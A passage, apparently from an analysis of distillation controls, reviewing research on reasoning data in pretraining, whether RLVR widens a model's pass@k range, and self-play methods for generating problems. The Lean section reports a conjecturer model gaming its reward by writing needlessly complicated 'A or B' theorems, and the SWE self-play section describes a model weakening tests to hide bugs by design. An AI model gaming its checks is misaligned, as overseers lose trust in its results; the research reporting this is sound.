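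This is good evidence that reasoning text in pretraining matters, but the corpus contained far more of it than any lab would get by accident. A fifth of the corpus was selected problems and solutions, whereas a crawl contains scattered answers among billions of pages on other subjects. More traces also don't always help. *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026) notes that under a fixed budget they displace text from which a model learns individual facts. In its experiments, the best mixture depended on how long the chains of reasoning were and how much of the material the traces covered.

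The useful text also doesn't have to come from a rival's model, since a lab can fill that fifth with its own models' solutions. Human writing can provide some of the same benefit, as Gandhi and colleagues found with mathematical web pages.

### Can a lab filter machine-written text out?

Microsoft AI made the most thorough public attempt to keep AI-generated content out of its training data. It scored the pages in its own crawl with an in-house detector, then staff inspected sites by hand and removed entire sites that had extensive AI-generated content. It also used no open training datasets and excluded Hugging Face and similar sites, which closes the most direct route for published reasoning traces to enter the data.

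Microsoft gives no accuracy figures for its detector, but tests of other detectors suggest what is possible. Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram caught 72% of fully machine-written English texts on a standard benchmark, but only 36% of machine-written texts in other languages. Their comparison implies that Pangram 4, a newer commercial detector, would catch about 87% of the English texts. Pangram 4 also rarely flags human writing. It flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022. If 30% of the pages in a crawl are machine-written and a filter removes 87% of those, about 5% of the remaining pages are still machine-written. With a filter that catches 72%, the share is 11%. Much of the benchmark text came from 2023 models, so the detectors may do worse on text from newer ones.

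Judging whole sites avoids some of these errors, because a detector that is unreliable on one page can be reliable over hundreds. But it will miss a chatbot's answer in a forum where people write most of the posts. Code is a larger gap. It made up more than half of Microsoft's pretraining data and runs to June 2025, when many programmers were already using AI assistants. Microsoft describes filters for files that conventional software tools generate, but none for code that language models wrote.

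Microsoft AI says its reinforcement learning started "with no prior exposure to reasoning traces", but it can't guarantee this by filtering its data. Its web data runs to September 2025. DeepSeek had let anyone read R1's full reasoning since January of that year, and people had posted such traces widely. Microsoft can more safely claim that it added no traces and removed most of the sources where they are common.

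### A corpus from before ChatGPT

A cleaner test would pretrain a model only on text from before late 2022, apply RLVR, and then evaluate it on newly written problems. Common Crawl has dozens of snapshots from that period. Comparing this model with one trained on a recent crawl would not isolate the effect of machine-written text, because a recent crawl also contains newer human mathematics and code. A fair comparison would use a second model trained on the same old corpus, with a known share replaced by later machine-written text on the same subjects and everything else unchanged. Akter and colleagues trained their models on 512 Nvidia H100 chips, so many labs could afford a first version.

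DeepSeek's experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, a model that predates o1, comes fairly close. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 18.1% of the 2025 AIME, compared with 4.6% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. The contest took place after the base model's release, so leaked answers cannot explain the gain. But the base model came out almost two years after ChatGPT, so its training data may have included chatbot answers.

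Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, controlled the whole pretraining corpus by working with chess. They pretrained models of up to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on synthetic reasoning traces, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Because of the fine-tuning step, the study does not test whether reasoning can start without such traces.

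The oldest evidence is STaR, which Zelikman and colleagues published in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Their model could not have been trained on ChatGPT's answers, yet it improved by training on its own correct solutions. The problems it was trained on were much easier than those on the AIME. Together with DeepSeek's result, STaR makes it likely that reinforcement learning would also work on a modern base model trained without frontier outputs, but how much weaker the result would be is unknown.

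### What distillation controls can still reach

No control can recall text that is already public. Common Crawl keeps its old snapshots, developers hold their own copies, and thousands of people have downloaded the published datasets. The supply keeps growing as users post answers from each new model. American labs train on the same web, so this text gives their rivals no special advantage, but it limits how much a rival loses when it is cut off from frontier models.

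Distillation controls can still stop a rival lab from choosing which frontier outputs it trains on. A lab that queries Claude directly can collect outputs on the tasks its own model fails, starting the day a new version comes out. A web crawl collects only what people happened to post, often months later. It contains especially little long agentic work, because few users publish a full record of an assistant's tool calls and corrections.

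Of the current measures, only hiding the reasoning trace also limits what reaches the web, since users cannot post reasoning they never see. It does not limit traces from open models such as R1, which anyone can generate in any quantity.

A rival that loses access to frontier models can still train on the web, including any frontier outputs posted there. MAI-Thinking-1 is therefore a fair comparison for judging the controls, even if some machine-written text got past Microsoft's filters. A model trained only on text from before ChatGPT would settle a scientific question about where reasoning comes from, but no rival has a reason to limit its training data that way.

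## Does reinforcement learning add ability or only bring it out?

RLVR trains a model on its own attempts, so it can strengthen only what the model already does at least occasionally. Some researchers conclude that it adds no ability and only makes a base model's rare successes common. If so, a rival without a teacher can't get beyond what its base model could already do with enough tries, and a frontier model's reasoning traces would give it abilities it can't develop itself. Otherwise, the traces mainly save the rival time.

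### Counting success over many attempts

Most of the dispute is about pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@256 shows which problems a model can solve when given many attempts, a range researchers often call its reasoning boundary.

Making exactly k attempts and looking for a success gives a noisy estimate. Researchers instead make n attempts, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute

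pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct attempt. The formula reduces to c/n when k = 1, and when k = n it gives 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. A benchmark score is the average of this value over the benchmark's problems.

Suppose a base model and its trained version each make 256 attempts at two problems, A and B.

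| Model | Correct on A | Correct on B | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 64 | 2 | 12.9% | 55.6% | 100% |
| Trained | 230 | 0 | 44.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The trained model does far better on a single attempt because it now solves A reliably. But it no longer solves B, and the base model overtakes it at ten attempts.

The boundary of what a model can solve depends on how many attempts it gets. A model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average has a 37% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Language models give every token at least a tiny probability, so any model could in principle write any solution, but in practice a solution is only useful if the model finds it within a feasible number of attempts.

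### The evidence for a ceiling

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with the same models after RLVR. For mathematics, they used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, mostly in versions trained by Zeng and colleagues. Each model made between 128 and 1,024 attempts per problem on six benchmarks. The trained models scored higher when only a few attempts were counted, but the base models overtook them once the number of attempts reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. Tests of programming and of reasoning about images showed the same pattern.

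The team also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and measured it along the way, both on those problems and on 821 new ones.

| Updates | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

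On new problems, most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 updates and most of the loss in pass@256 came later.

The trained models also solved few problems that their base models had not. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had missed. By contrast, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 scored higher than its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues concluded that models trained with RLVR stay within the base model's range, while distillation adds new ways of reasoning.

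That last comparison was uneven because DeepSeek's distilled model had imitated 800,000 examples. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) made a fairer one in *The Invisible Leash* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with either SFT or reinforcement learning. SFT raised pass@256 on four of six benchmarks and left it unchanged on the other two, while reinforcement learning lowered it on four. On Minerva, the model trained with reinforcement learning solved 40.8% of the problems with one attempt, compared with 36.0% for the SFT model. With 256 attempts it solved 55.1%, compared with 66.9% for the SFT model and 63.2% for the base model.

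The evidence that RLVR adds little is stronger than the evidence that it always narrows the range of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, and with 256 attempts per problem (k = 256), all six trained models scored slightly above the base model on MATH-500, at 96.4–97.4% against 96.2%. On the new olympiad problems, three of the six matched or slightly exceeded the base model.

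### Longer training

The best-known reply is ProRL, a 2025 project in which Nvidia researchers argued that earlier runs had been too short. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) summarizes their claim as saying that prolonged training expands the boundary and keeps the trained model ahead. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO for much longer than usual. To keep it exploring, they penalized drift from a reference model and periodically replaced that reference with a newer version. They started from a model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, so even a complete success would not have shown what a lab can do without a teacher.

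Wu and colleagues, four of whom had worked on ProRL, later tested its models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. The second version solved 48 questions that its starting model had never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Of the 48 newly solved questions, 39 were outside mathematics. Mathematics left little room for improvement because the starting model had solved 1,411 of the 1,547 questions. The trained model solved 9 of the remaining 136.

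Results varied widely between puzzles. On a hard graph-colouring task, training raised accuracy on single attempts from 12% to 96%, but the trained and starting models both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three other tasks, including a harder colouring puzzle, the trained model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, it scored 28% on single attempts against the starting model's 4%, but 30% against 40% with 1,024 attempts. Long training can therefore extend a model's range on particular tasks, but even ProRL's own models lost more questions than they gained. Stronger models lost far fewer. Two 14-billion-parameter models lost about 1% of the questions that their starting models could solve, compared with 7% for ProRL's second version.

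### Lucky guesses

A large k gives a model many chances to reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. This is a particular problem on the AIME because each question has only 1,000 possible answers. Random guessing would give a pass@k of 23% at k = 256, 64% at k = 1,024 and 99.97% at k = 8,192. At 8,192 attempts on the 2024 contest, ProRL's starting model scored 93.3% and its first trained version 83.3%. Both scores are lower than random guessing would get, so they are almost no use for comparing the models' reasoning.

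Guessing may also favor base models, because their answers are more varied. ProRL's training raised average accuracy on mathematics tests from 54.5% to 65.4%, while the entropy of the final answers, a measure of how varied they are, fell from 1.30 to 0.66. A model that keeps giving the same wrong answer has fewer chances to be right by accident. The base model may therefore have only guessed correctly on some of the questions that trained models "lost".

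Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the solutions to the hardest problems by hand. On GSM8K, the base model had solved 25 problems with an accuracy below 5%, and at least one solution was sound for 24 of them. The same was true for 23 of the trained model's 25. On the AIME, after they removed problems that a model could guess without reasoning, at least one solution was sound for five of the base model's six clear cases and four of the trained model's six. These samples are small, and they show only that a sound solution existed. The programming results are better evidence, since a program is very unlikely to pass a set of tests by luck. Guessing probably exaggerates the base models' advantage in mathematics but does not account for all of it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) notes that studies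 which judge the reasoning as well as the answer have been more favorable to RLVR.

### Gains hidden by losses

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a falling pass@256 does not show that a model has learned nothing new. If the model solves a problem with probability p, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which rises with p at a rate of

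k(1 − p)^(k−1)

This rate is very large when p is near zero but quickly becomes negligible as p rises. Suppose one of 8 rollouts succeeds, which suggests that p is about 1/8. Pass@256 is then within about 10⁻¹⁵ of 1, and further training on the problem cannot raise it noticeably. GRPO gets no training signal from groups in which every attempt fails, so it trains almost entirely on problems whose pass@256 is already close to 1. The updates also keep narrowing the range of approaches the model tries.

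Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over the 7,500 MATH training problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, mostly early in training, but a larger number that it had solved became unsolvable.

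The team then trained a version only on problems the model had just failed in all eight rollouts. Each failure earned a reward of −1, with no group average subtracted, so the updates pushed the model away from approaches that had not worked. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on both harder benchmarks, without a teacher. A more refined version, which weights each problem by how much its pass@k could still improve, reached 63.3% on the 2025 AIME at k = 256, compared with 53.3% for the base model and 46.7% for ordinary GRPO. But the 10-point gain over the base model amounts to three problems, and on the other three benchmarks the method did little more than preserve the base model's range. It also lost some accuracy on single attempts.

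*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues the opposite, that ordinary RLVR can only exploit, preserve or collapse what the base model already contains. The two positions are closer than they sound, because some of Chen and colleagues' "unsolvable" problems were probably just very hard. If training raises the success rate on a problem from one in a thousand to one in two, the base model could technically already solve it, but for anyone using the model the ability is new.

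### Mode-covering and mode-seeking training

*Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, tries to reconcile the conflicting results. It finds that reinforcement learning is better at improving single attempts, while distillation more efficiently widens the range of problems a model can solve in many attempts. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues develop the same argument in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained eight small base models on the same questions by each method, and applied both in turn where their budget allowed. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics tests for six of the models.

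| Base model | Before training | Distillation | Reinforcement learning | Distillation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3% | 35.8% | 40.3% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5% | 61.1% | 64.6% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6% | 13.5% | 14.7% | 21.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2% | 19.8% | 24.3% | 30.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.1% | 36.6% | 64.7% | – |

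Reinforcement learning beat distillation on seven of the eight models. The exception was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which tends to write Python code and make up the code's output. Reinforcement learning strengthened this habit, while imitating a teacher removed it. At large k, however, distillation raised pass@k more than reinforcement learning did.

The proposed explanation rests on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the quantity that classical distillation reduces. Its value depends on the order of the two distributions. If p(y) and q(y) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student write solution y, the two directions are

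KL(p‖q) = sum over y of p(y) log[p(y)/q(y)]

KL(q‖p) = sum over y of q(y) log[q(y)/p(y)]

The first direction averages over the teacher's solutions. It becomes very large if the student almost never writes something that the teacher often writes, so the student has to cover all the teacher's common solutions, or modes. Training that minimizes it is called mode-covering, and ordinary distillation works this way, even from text alone. The second direction averages over the student's own solutions. It penalizes the student for writing what the teacher would not, but hardly at all for leaving out some of what the teacher would write. Training that minimizes it is called mode-seeking, because the student can settle on a single mode.

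Suppose a teacher uses two good methods equally often and makes an error 1% of the time. Two students learn from it, but neither can copy it perfectly. One uses both methods and makes many errors, and the other uses a single method almost every time.

| | Method A | Method B | Errors | KL(p‖q) | KL(q‖p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | – | – |
| Broad student | 35% | 35% | 30% | 0.31 | 0.78 |
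| Narrow student | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Mode-covering training favors the broad student, while mode-seeking training favors the narrow one. In this example, the narrow student is right 99% of the time, but it will do poorly on a problem that only method B can solve.

Reinforcement learning has no teacher, but Javaheri and colleagues show that it can behave as if it were imitating an ideal one. Imagine a teacher that writes each solution with probability proportional to exp(r(y)/β), where r(y) is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, and β is a small positive number. Substituting this into the second formula gives

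KL(q‖p) = −(1/β)(E[r] + βH(q)) + constant

where E[r] is the student's expected reward and H(q) is the entropy of its solutions. Minimizing this divergence is therefore the same as maximizing the reward plus a bonus for variety. As β shrinks towards zero, the bonus disappears and only the reward is left. A model that always writes the same correct solution then scores as well as one that knows ten.

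This theory explains well why reinforcement learning makes a model less varied. It explains the pass@k results less convincingly, and Javaheri and colleagues call that part speculative. Pass@k counts solved problems, so a model that reliably produced one good solution to every problem would score perfectly at any k. To explain why a trained model stops solving some problems altogether, the theory needs a further step, in which training on common problems strengthens habits that crowd out the unusual approaches rare problems need.

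### What a rival can still gain

The base model can solve far more problems over many attempts than reinforcement learning currently gets it to solve in one. On the new olympiad problems, Qwen2.5-7B could solve 69% within 256 attempts, but none of the six algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared got it above 29% on single attempts. A rival can therefore do a lot to improve the model's first answers, which are what most users care about, before the base model's limit matters. Where a program can check the results, the rival can also run the base model many times and keep the answers that pass.

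Longer training on the same problems is a poor way to raise the ceiling, since it lowered pass@256 in most of these experiments. New problems near the limit of the model's ability look more promising. So does learning from failures, though the evidence for that comes from a single 7-billion-parameter model. A stronger base model helps most directly. The rival can build one by pretraining on more and better data, as the leading lab must, so the ceiling can't be permanent for a lab with enough resources.

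So far, large and consistent gains in pass@256 have come only with a teacher. Cai and colleagues trained five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in three rounds. In each round they found problems at the edge of a model's range, fine-tuned it on teacher traces for just 20 of them, and then applied GRPO. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points with this method but fell by 0.5 under plain RLVR. The models also solved 226 of 538 problems that they had failed on all 256 earlier attempts.

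Those averages may overstate how much the teacher is needed. Plain RLVR also lacked the careful selection of problems, so the difference can't all be due to the traces. On one of the five models, Qwen3-8B, plain RLVR raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 12.2% to 36.7%, a larger gain than the version with a teacher produced. Some starting scores were also suspiciously low. A newer 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 solved none of the 2024 AIME on single attempts, although DeepSeek's earlier distilled Llama of the same size had solved half. A limit on answer length or a formatting problem may have held the scores down, in which case some of the improvement only restored ability the models already had.

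The teacher doesn't have to be a frontier model, either. In most of Javaheri and colleagues' experiments it was Qwen2.5-14B, which had itself learned to reason through reinforcement learning on checkable problems. A rival lab can train its largest model the same way and distill it into smaller ones. Starting with distillation added only about a point for the Qwen models but six or seven for Gemma and Llama, so labs with weak base models again have the most to gain from a teacher. The rival's largest model is the difficult case because the lab has nothing stronger of its own to copy. None of these experiments used a model with more than 32 billion parameters, so they don't show how low the ceiling would be for a rival's largest model.

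## Can a model supply its own problems and training data?

Reinforcement learning gradually uses up its problems, because the model learns only from groups of attempts at the same problem that contain both successes and failures. Once it solves a problem 99% of the time, only 15% of groups of 16 attempts contain a failure. It may never learn to solve the problems on which every attempt fails. A lab with a frontier teacher can have it write new problems at the right level, but a lab without one has to get them from people, existing documents or its own model.

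Self-play in games inspired the use of the lab's own model to supply problems and training data. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, starting from only the rules. Each game produced new positions to learn from, and the rules determined the winner. A language model learning to reason has no opponent, so researchers have it invent problems as well as solve them. They also need a way to tell which answers are right.

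### Problems checked by a Python interpreter

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a single model write small programming tasks and then solve them. Each task involves a program, an input and the resulting output. For example, a program that returns the second-largest number in a list would turn the input [4, 9, 7] into the output 7. In deduction tasks, the model gets the program and the input and predicts the output. In abduction tasks, it gets the program and the output and tries to find an input that would produce that output. In induction tasks, it gets several inputs and outputs with a short description, and writes the program.

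At the start of each round, the model looks at a few of its earlier tasks and proposes different ones. A Python interpreter runs each proposed program twice. The training procedure discards the task if the program crashes, uses certain risky packages or gives two different outputs. Otherwise, the output becomes the correct answer, so the model can propose a task without being able to solve it. The model then attempts the surviving tasks, and the interpreter checks its answers. In abduction tasks, the interpreter accepts any input that produces the right output. The procedure then updates the model based on how well it proposed and solved tasks.

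The reward for proposing a task depends on s, the share of attempts at it that succeed:

r = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1

Impossible and trivial tasks therefore get no reward. Zhao and colleagues describe the aim as moderate difficulty, but the reward is largest for tasks the model rarely solves. A task solved in one of eight attempts gets 0.875, while one solved in four gets 0.5.

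The only example supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged. The table shows average scores on three programming and six mathematics benchmarks before and after training.

| Starting model | Programming | Mathematics | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5% → 31.6% | 3.4% → 6.8% | 16.0% → 19.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0% → 55.2% | 27.5% → 38.4% | 39.8% → 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 51.2% → 54.9% | 18.8% → 26.5% | 35.0% → 40.7% |
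| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 56.6% → 61.6% | 23.9% → 39.1% | 40.2% → 50.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 60.0% → 63.6% | 20.2% → 43.0% | 40.1% → 53.3% |

Mathematics scores improved most, although the self-play training used only code. Zhao and colleagues also note that their best 7-billion-parameter model, at 50.4%, beat earlier ones trained on thousands of problems that people had selected. The strongest of those, from the Open-Reasoner-Zero project, scored 48.6%. But that model was trained from the plain Qwen2.5-7B, and self-play from the same starting model reached only 46.8%, almost the same as Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version (46.7%). Self-play thus roughly matched conventional training without any collected problems, but the results did not show that invented problems are better.

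Training the model to propose tasks also mattered less than one would expect from the design. The average for Qwen2.5-7B fell by just 1.4 points when the team trained the model only to solve tasks. It fell by 3 points when the model no longer saw its earlier tasks, and by 3.5 when it practised only deduction. Varied tasks seem to have helped more than carefully adjusted difficulty.

### Answers from votes and from documents

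A Python interpreter cannot check a question written in ordinary language. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, let the model vote instead. They start with two copies of a base model, a challenger that writes mathematics questions and a solver that answers each one ten times. The solver's most common answer counts as correct. If a share v of the answers agree with it, the challenger earns

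1 − 2|v − 1/2|

minus a penalty if the question resembles others in the batch. The reward peaks when half the answers agree. The solver then trains on the questions for which between three and seven of its ten answers agreed. Three rounds of this raised the average of Qwen3-4B-Base on seven mathematics benchmarks by 6.5 points. However, a vote measures only agreement. If the solver makes the same mistake in most of its attempts, training reinforces the mistake.

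*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) takes the answers from documents. Its challenger reads a passage from one of 20,000 web documents, writes a question and extracts the answer. The solver does not get the passage, so the challenger's questions can cover information that the model has not already learned. Early in training, the challenger used a passage about eclipses to ask for the diameter of the Moon. Later, it used the same passage to write a question about an alien moon and star that look equally large in the sky, and the solver had to work out the distance to the star.

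The team ran all the methods on the same base models. The OctoThinker models are Llama models with extra mid-training. Scores are averages over eleven benchmarks.

| Source of problems | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | OctoThinker-3B | OctoThinker-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 35.8% | 43.0% | 14.7% | 20.5% |
| Own questions, majority vote | 39.5% | 46.3% | 20.3% | 29.9% |
| Own programs, Python | 40.7% | 46.5% | 21.7% | 29.4% |
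| Questions from a fixed 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 | 43.0% | 45.6% | 21.0% | 28.2% |
| Own questions about documents | 44.9% | 48.7% | 25.2% | 32.4% |

Documents gave the best result every time. Questions from a larger model did worse than self-play with Python on three of the four models. The larger model could not adapt its questions as the solver improved, and it was far from the frontier, so this is not a fair test of a frontier teacher. But it suggests that suiting questions to the learner can matter more than having a stronger model write them.

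Liu and colleagues also compared ways of rewarding the challenger. On Qwen3-4B, the reward from *Absolute Zero* gave an average of 40.7%, the one from *R-Zero* gave 43.6%, and their own gave 44.9%. Theirs is

exp(−(s(1 − s) − 0.25)²/0.02)

which equals 1 when half the attempts succeed and about 0.37 when one in eight does. Aiming for tasks that are only just solvable was therefore the worst of these choices. Huang and colleagues give a theoretical reason to prefer a success rate of one half. The distance between the current solver and an ideal one is at least proportional to s(1 − s), so a question with an intermediate success rate guarantees the most room for learning.

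### How the loops break down

When majority votes supply the labels, the gains soon reverse. In one of Huang and colleagues' tests, the 4-billion-parameter model peaked at 49.1% in the third round and fell to 46.5% in the fourth. As the questions became harder, the share of correct labels, with GPT-4o as the judge, fell from 79% in the first round to 69% in the second and 63% in the third.

Wrong labels cannot be the whole explanation. In a separate check with Google's Gemini as the judge, a 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline when 71% of its labels were still correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until only 49% of its labels were correct.

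Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, found that the questions deteriorated over time. They had GPT-5.6 Sol examine 200 questions from each round of the voting method. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth, because many lacked a condition or contradicted themselves. The filter made this worse, and only 28% of the questions it kept in the fifth round were valid. This is probably because nonsensical questions often produce split answers, which both the filter and the challenger's reward favor.

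The questions also became less varied. Three types made up 59.5% of a sample from the fifth round. The method penalizes a question in proportion to the number of similar ones in the batch, but it measures similarity by wording. It split the most common type into 22 groups, so each question of that type received only a small penalty.

To test whether invalid questions harm training, Li and colleagues trained one model on 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid, and another on the same set with the invalid ones repaired. The first model scored 46.5% and the second 49.9%. Their remedy is to train the solver to recognize invalid questions before self-play begins. During self-play, the challenger loses reward if the solver labels a question invalid in more than half of its responses. A frozen copy of the base model also compares each question with eight others from the batch and rejects it if any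 is the same task in different words. If a fraction p of the batch poses the same task as a question, that question survives with a probability of about (1 − p)^8, which is 43% when p is 10% and 6% when p is 30%.

Over ten rounds on Qwen3-4B, the original method ended 11.6 points below the base model, while the repaired one ended 5.8 points above it and was still at its peak. The repaired method still relies on a teacher, because GPT-5.6 Sol supplied the labels for the initial training. That training alone raised the average by less than a point, so the outside model contributed a filter more than mathematical skill. People could also label the questions, but that would cost more.

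*R-Diverse* (2026) addresses the same narrowing by storing earlier questions and comparing the skills they require, but it gained less than a point over the original in Li and colleagues' tests. In *MM-Zero*, a model trained to interpret images was still improving in its fifth round, so early decline is not universal.

### Model collapse and outside checks

Model collapse is the decline that can follow when developers repeatedly train models on earlier models' unfiltered outputs. Rare material disappears first. If a model uses a certain method in 1% of its solutions, a sample of 100 solutions has a 37% chance of containing no example of it, and a model trained only on that sample may lose the method for good. Each model also learns errors from the previous model's output. Huang and colleagues suspect that such a process contributed to the decline they saw, but did not test this.

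Checking the outputs stops most errors from being passed on. Suppose a share c of the model's solutions are correct, and the check accepts a fraction a of the wrong ones and rejects a fraction b of the correct ones. The correct share of the accepted solutions is then

c(1 − b)/[c(1 − b) + (1 − c)a]

If the model is right 20% of the time, and the check accepts 1% of wrong solutions (a) and rejects 10% of correct ones (b), then 96% of the accepted solutions are correct. The lab has to discard about four fifths of what the model writes to reach that accuracy. Checking does not restore lost variety, so the lab still needs a supply of new problems.

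Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, measured how much self-play depends on checking the problems a model writes. They had Qwen3-4B-Base write Python programs and predict their outputs. Its predictions were initially 14% accurate. When they admitted to the training set only programs that ran successfully and gave the same output twice, accuracy rose to 71%. When they admitted every program, it fell to 0.2%, even though the solver's reward still came from running the programs. The training set had filled up with programs whose output depended on chance or on how Python displays a number.

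With the check in place, training the solver did not require the right answers. Rewarding it only for agreement among its own 16 attempts still gave 67%. Without the check, the same reward trained it to give one answer consistently, right or wrong.

The loop tolerated a few bad programs. Letting through 5% of the programs that failed the check left accuracy almost unchanged, and letting through 20% lowered it by about 2 points. Letting through 40% reduced accuracy to 0.4%. In ordinary RLVR, by contrast, a Qwen model learned well even with reversed rewards on 40% of its questions. These errors are different, but Pu and colleagues plausibly argue that self-play is more fragile because bad tasks also change what the model proposes next.

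Strict checking prevented collapse, but progress still stopped late in training, when fewer than 1% of the proposed tasks entered the training set. Relaxing the check after 150 steps made the results worse. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding outside tasks.

### Theorems in Lean

Formal mathematics has the most reliable check. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. A model can train on any theorem stated in Lean, even if no proof is known, because Lean can check whether the model's proof is correct.

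Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, started with about 3,300 theorems and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that could already write Lean proofs. One copy of the model, the solver, tried to prove the theorems. For each theorem it had not yet proved, another copy, the conjecturer, wrote a simpler, related one, and the solver then attempted both.

Lean can guarantee that a proof is correct but not that the theorem is worth proving, and the conjecturer learned to exploit this. It earned more for theorems that were hard but provable, and it learned to produce them by making the statements needlessly complicated. Eventually more than 80% of its theorems had conclusions of the form "A or B", and they no longer helped the solver.

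The team therefore added a third copy, the guide, which scores each new theorem for relevance and simplicity. The conjecturer's reward became this score multiplied by the reward for difficulty. With the guide, the system took fewer than 80 rounds to pass the estimated ceiling for reinforcement learning on the original theorems alone, and its own estimated ceiling was 7% higher. After 200 rounds, the small model had proved more of the theorems than DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter version could prove in four attempts each. The comparison is uneven, because the small model had trained on these theorems and attempted each one about 1,600 times. The system's continued improvement over such a long run is better evidence for self-play.

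Two small OpenAI models helped set up the experiment by doing tasks that don't require a frontier model. One removed theorems that were impossible to prove because of errors in translating them into Lean, and the other wrote about 2,000 examples to teach the guide its output format.

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, prove that such a loop can make the number of proved theorems grow exponentially. Their conjecturer moves at random between neighboring theorems, and the result requires the network of theorems to be well connected. The result also depends on assumptions about what a trained prover can do, so real systems might still plateau even though self-play does not inevitably do so.

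### Bugs in real software

There is far more software than there are theorems in Lean, and software can be checked by running it. It also contains knowledge that a model could not get from an interpreter alone. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) argues that someone who could only experiment with Python would master the language but learn little of what real codebases contain.

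Their system gives a model a working copy of a software project, with no instructions for testing it. In one role, the model works out how to run the tests and then breaks the code, either by deleting parts of it or by undoing an old change. It also weakens the tests to hide the bug. The system accepts the bug only if tests that passed before now fail. It also restores each altered file in turn, and rejects the bug if restoring any one of them fixes nothing. In its other role, the model sees which tests have been weakened and has to repair the code so that the original tests pass. If s is the share of repairs that succeed, the reward for creating a bug is

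−1 if the bug fails the checks, −0.8 if s = 0 or s = 1, and otherwise 1 − 1.8s

Failed repairs become new bugs, since a half-fixed program resembles the mistakes that programmers really make.

The researchers, most of them at Meta, began with a version of the company's 32-billion-parameter Code World Model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Self-play raised its score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. The self-play model stayed ahead of one trained on the same projects with bug descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. Its skill carried over to the benchmarks even though they describe bugs in ordinary language, and it had never seen such descriptions in self-play. People still had to use judgment in writing the prompts, because simply asking for bugs produced trivial one-line changes.

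This is the strongest published evidence that a model can create useful practice for itself outside mathematics. The practice still depends on code that people wrote. A rival can download plenty of that code, but *Socratic-SWE* (2026) describes good software tasks as scarce. *SWE-growth* (2026) reintroduces a teacher, a fixed model that attempts the same repairs as the student. The teacher's attempts can show which bugs are hard but solvable.

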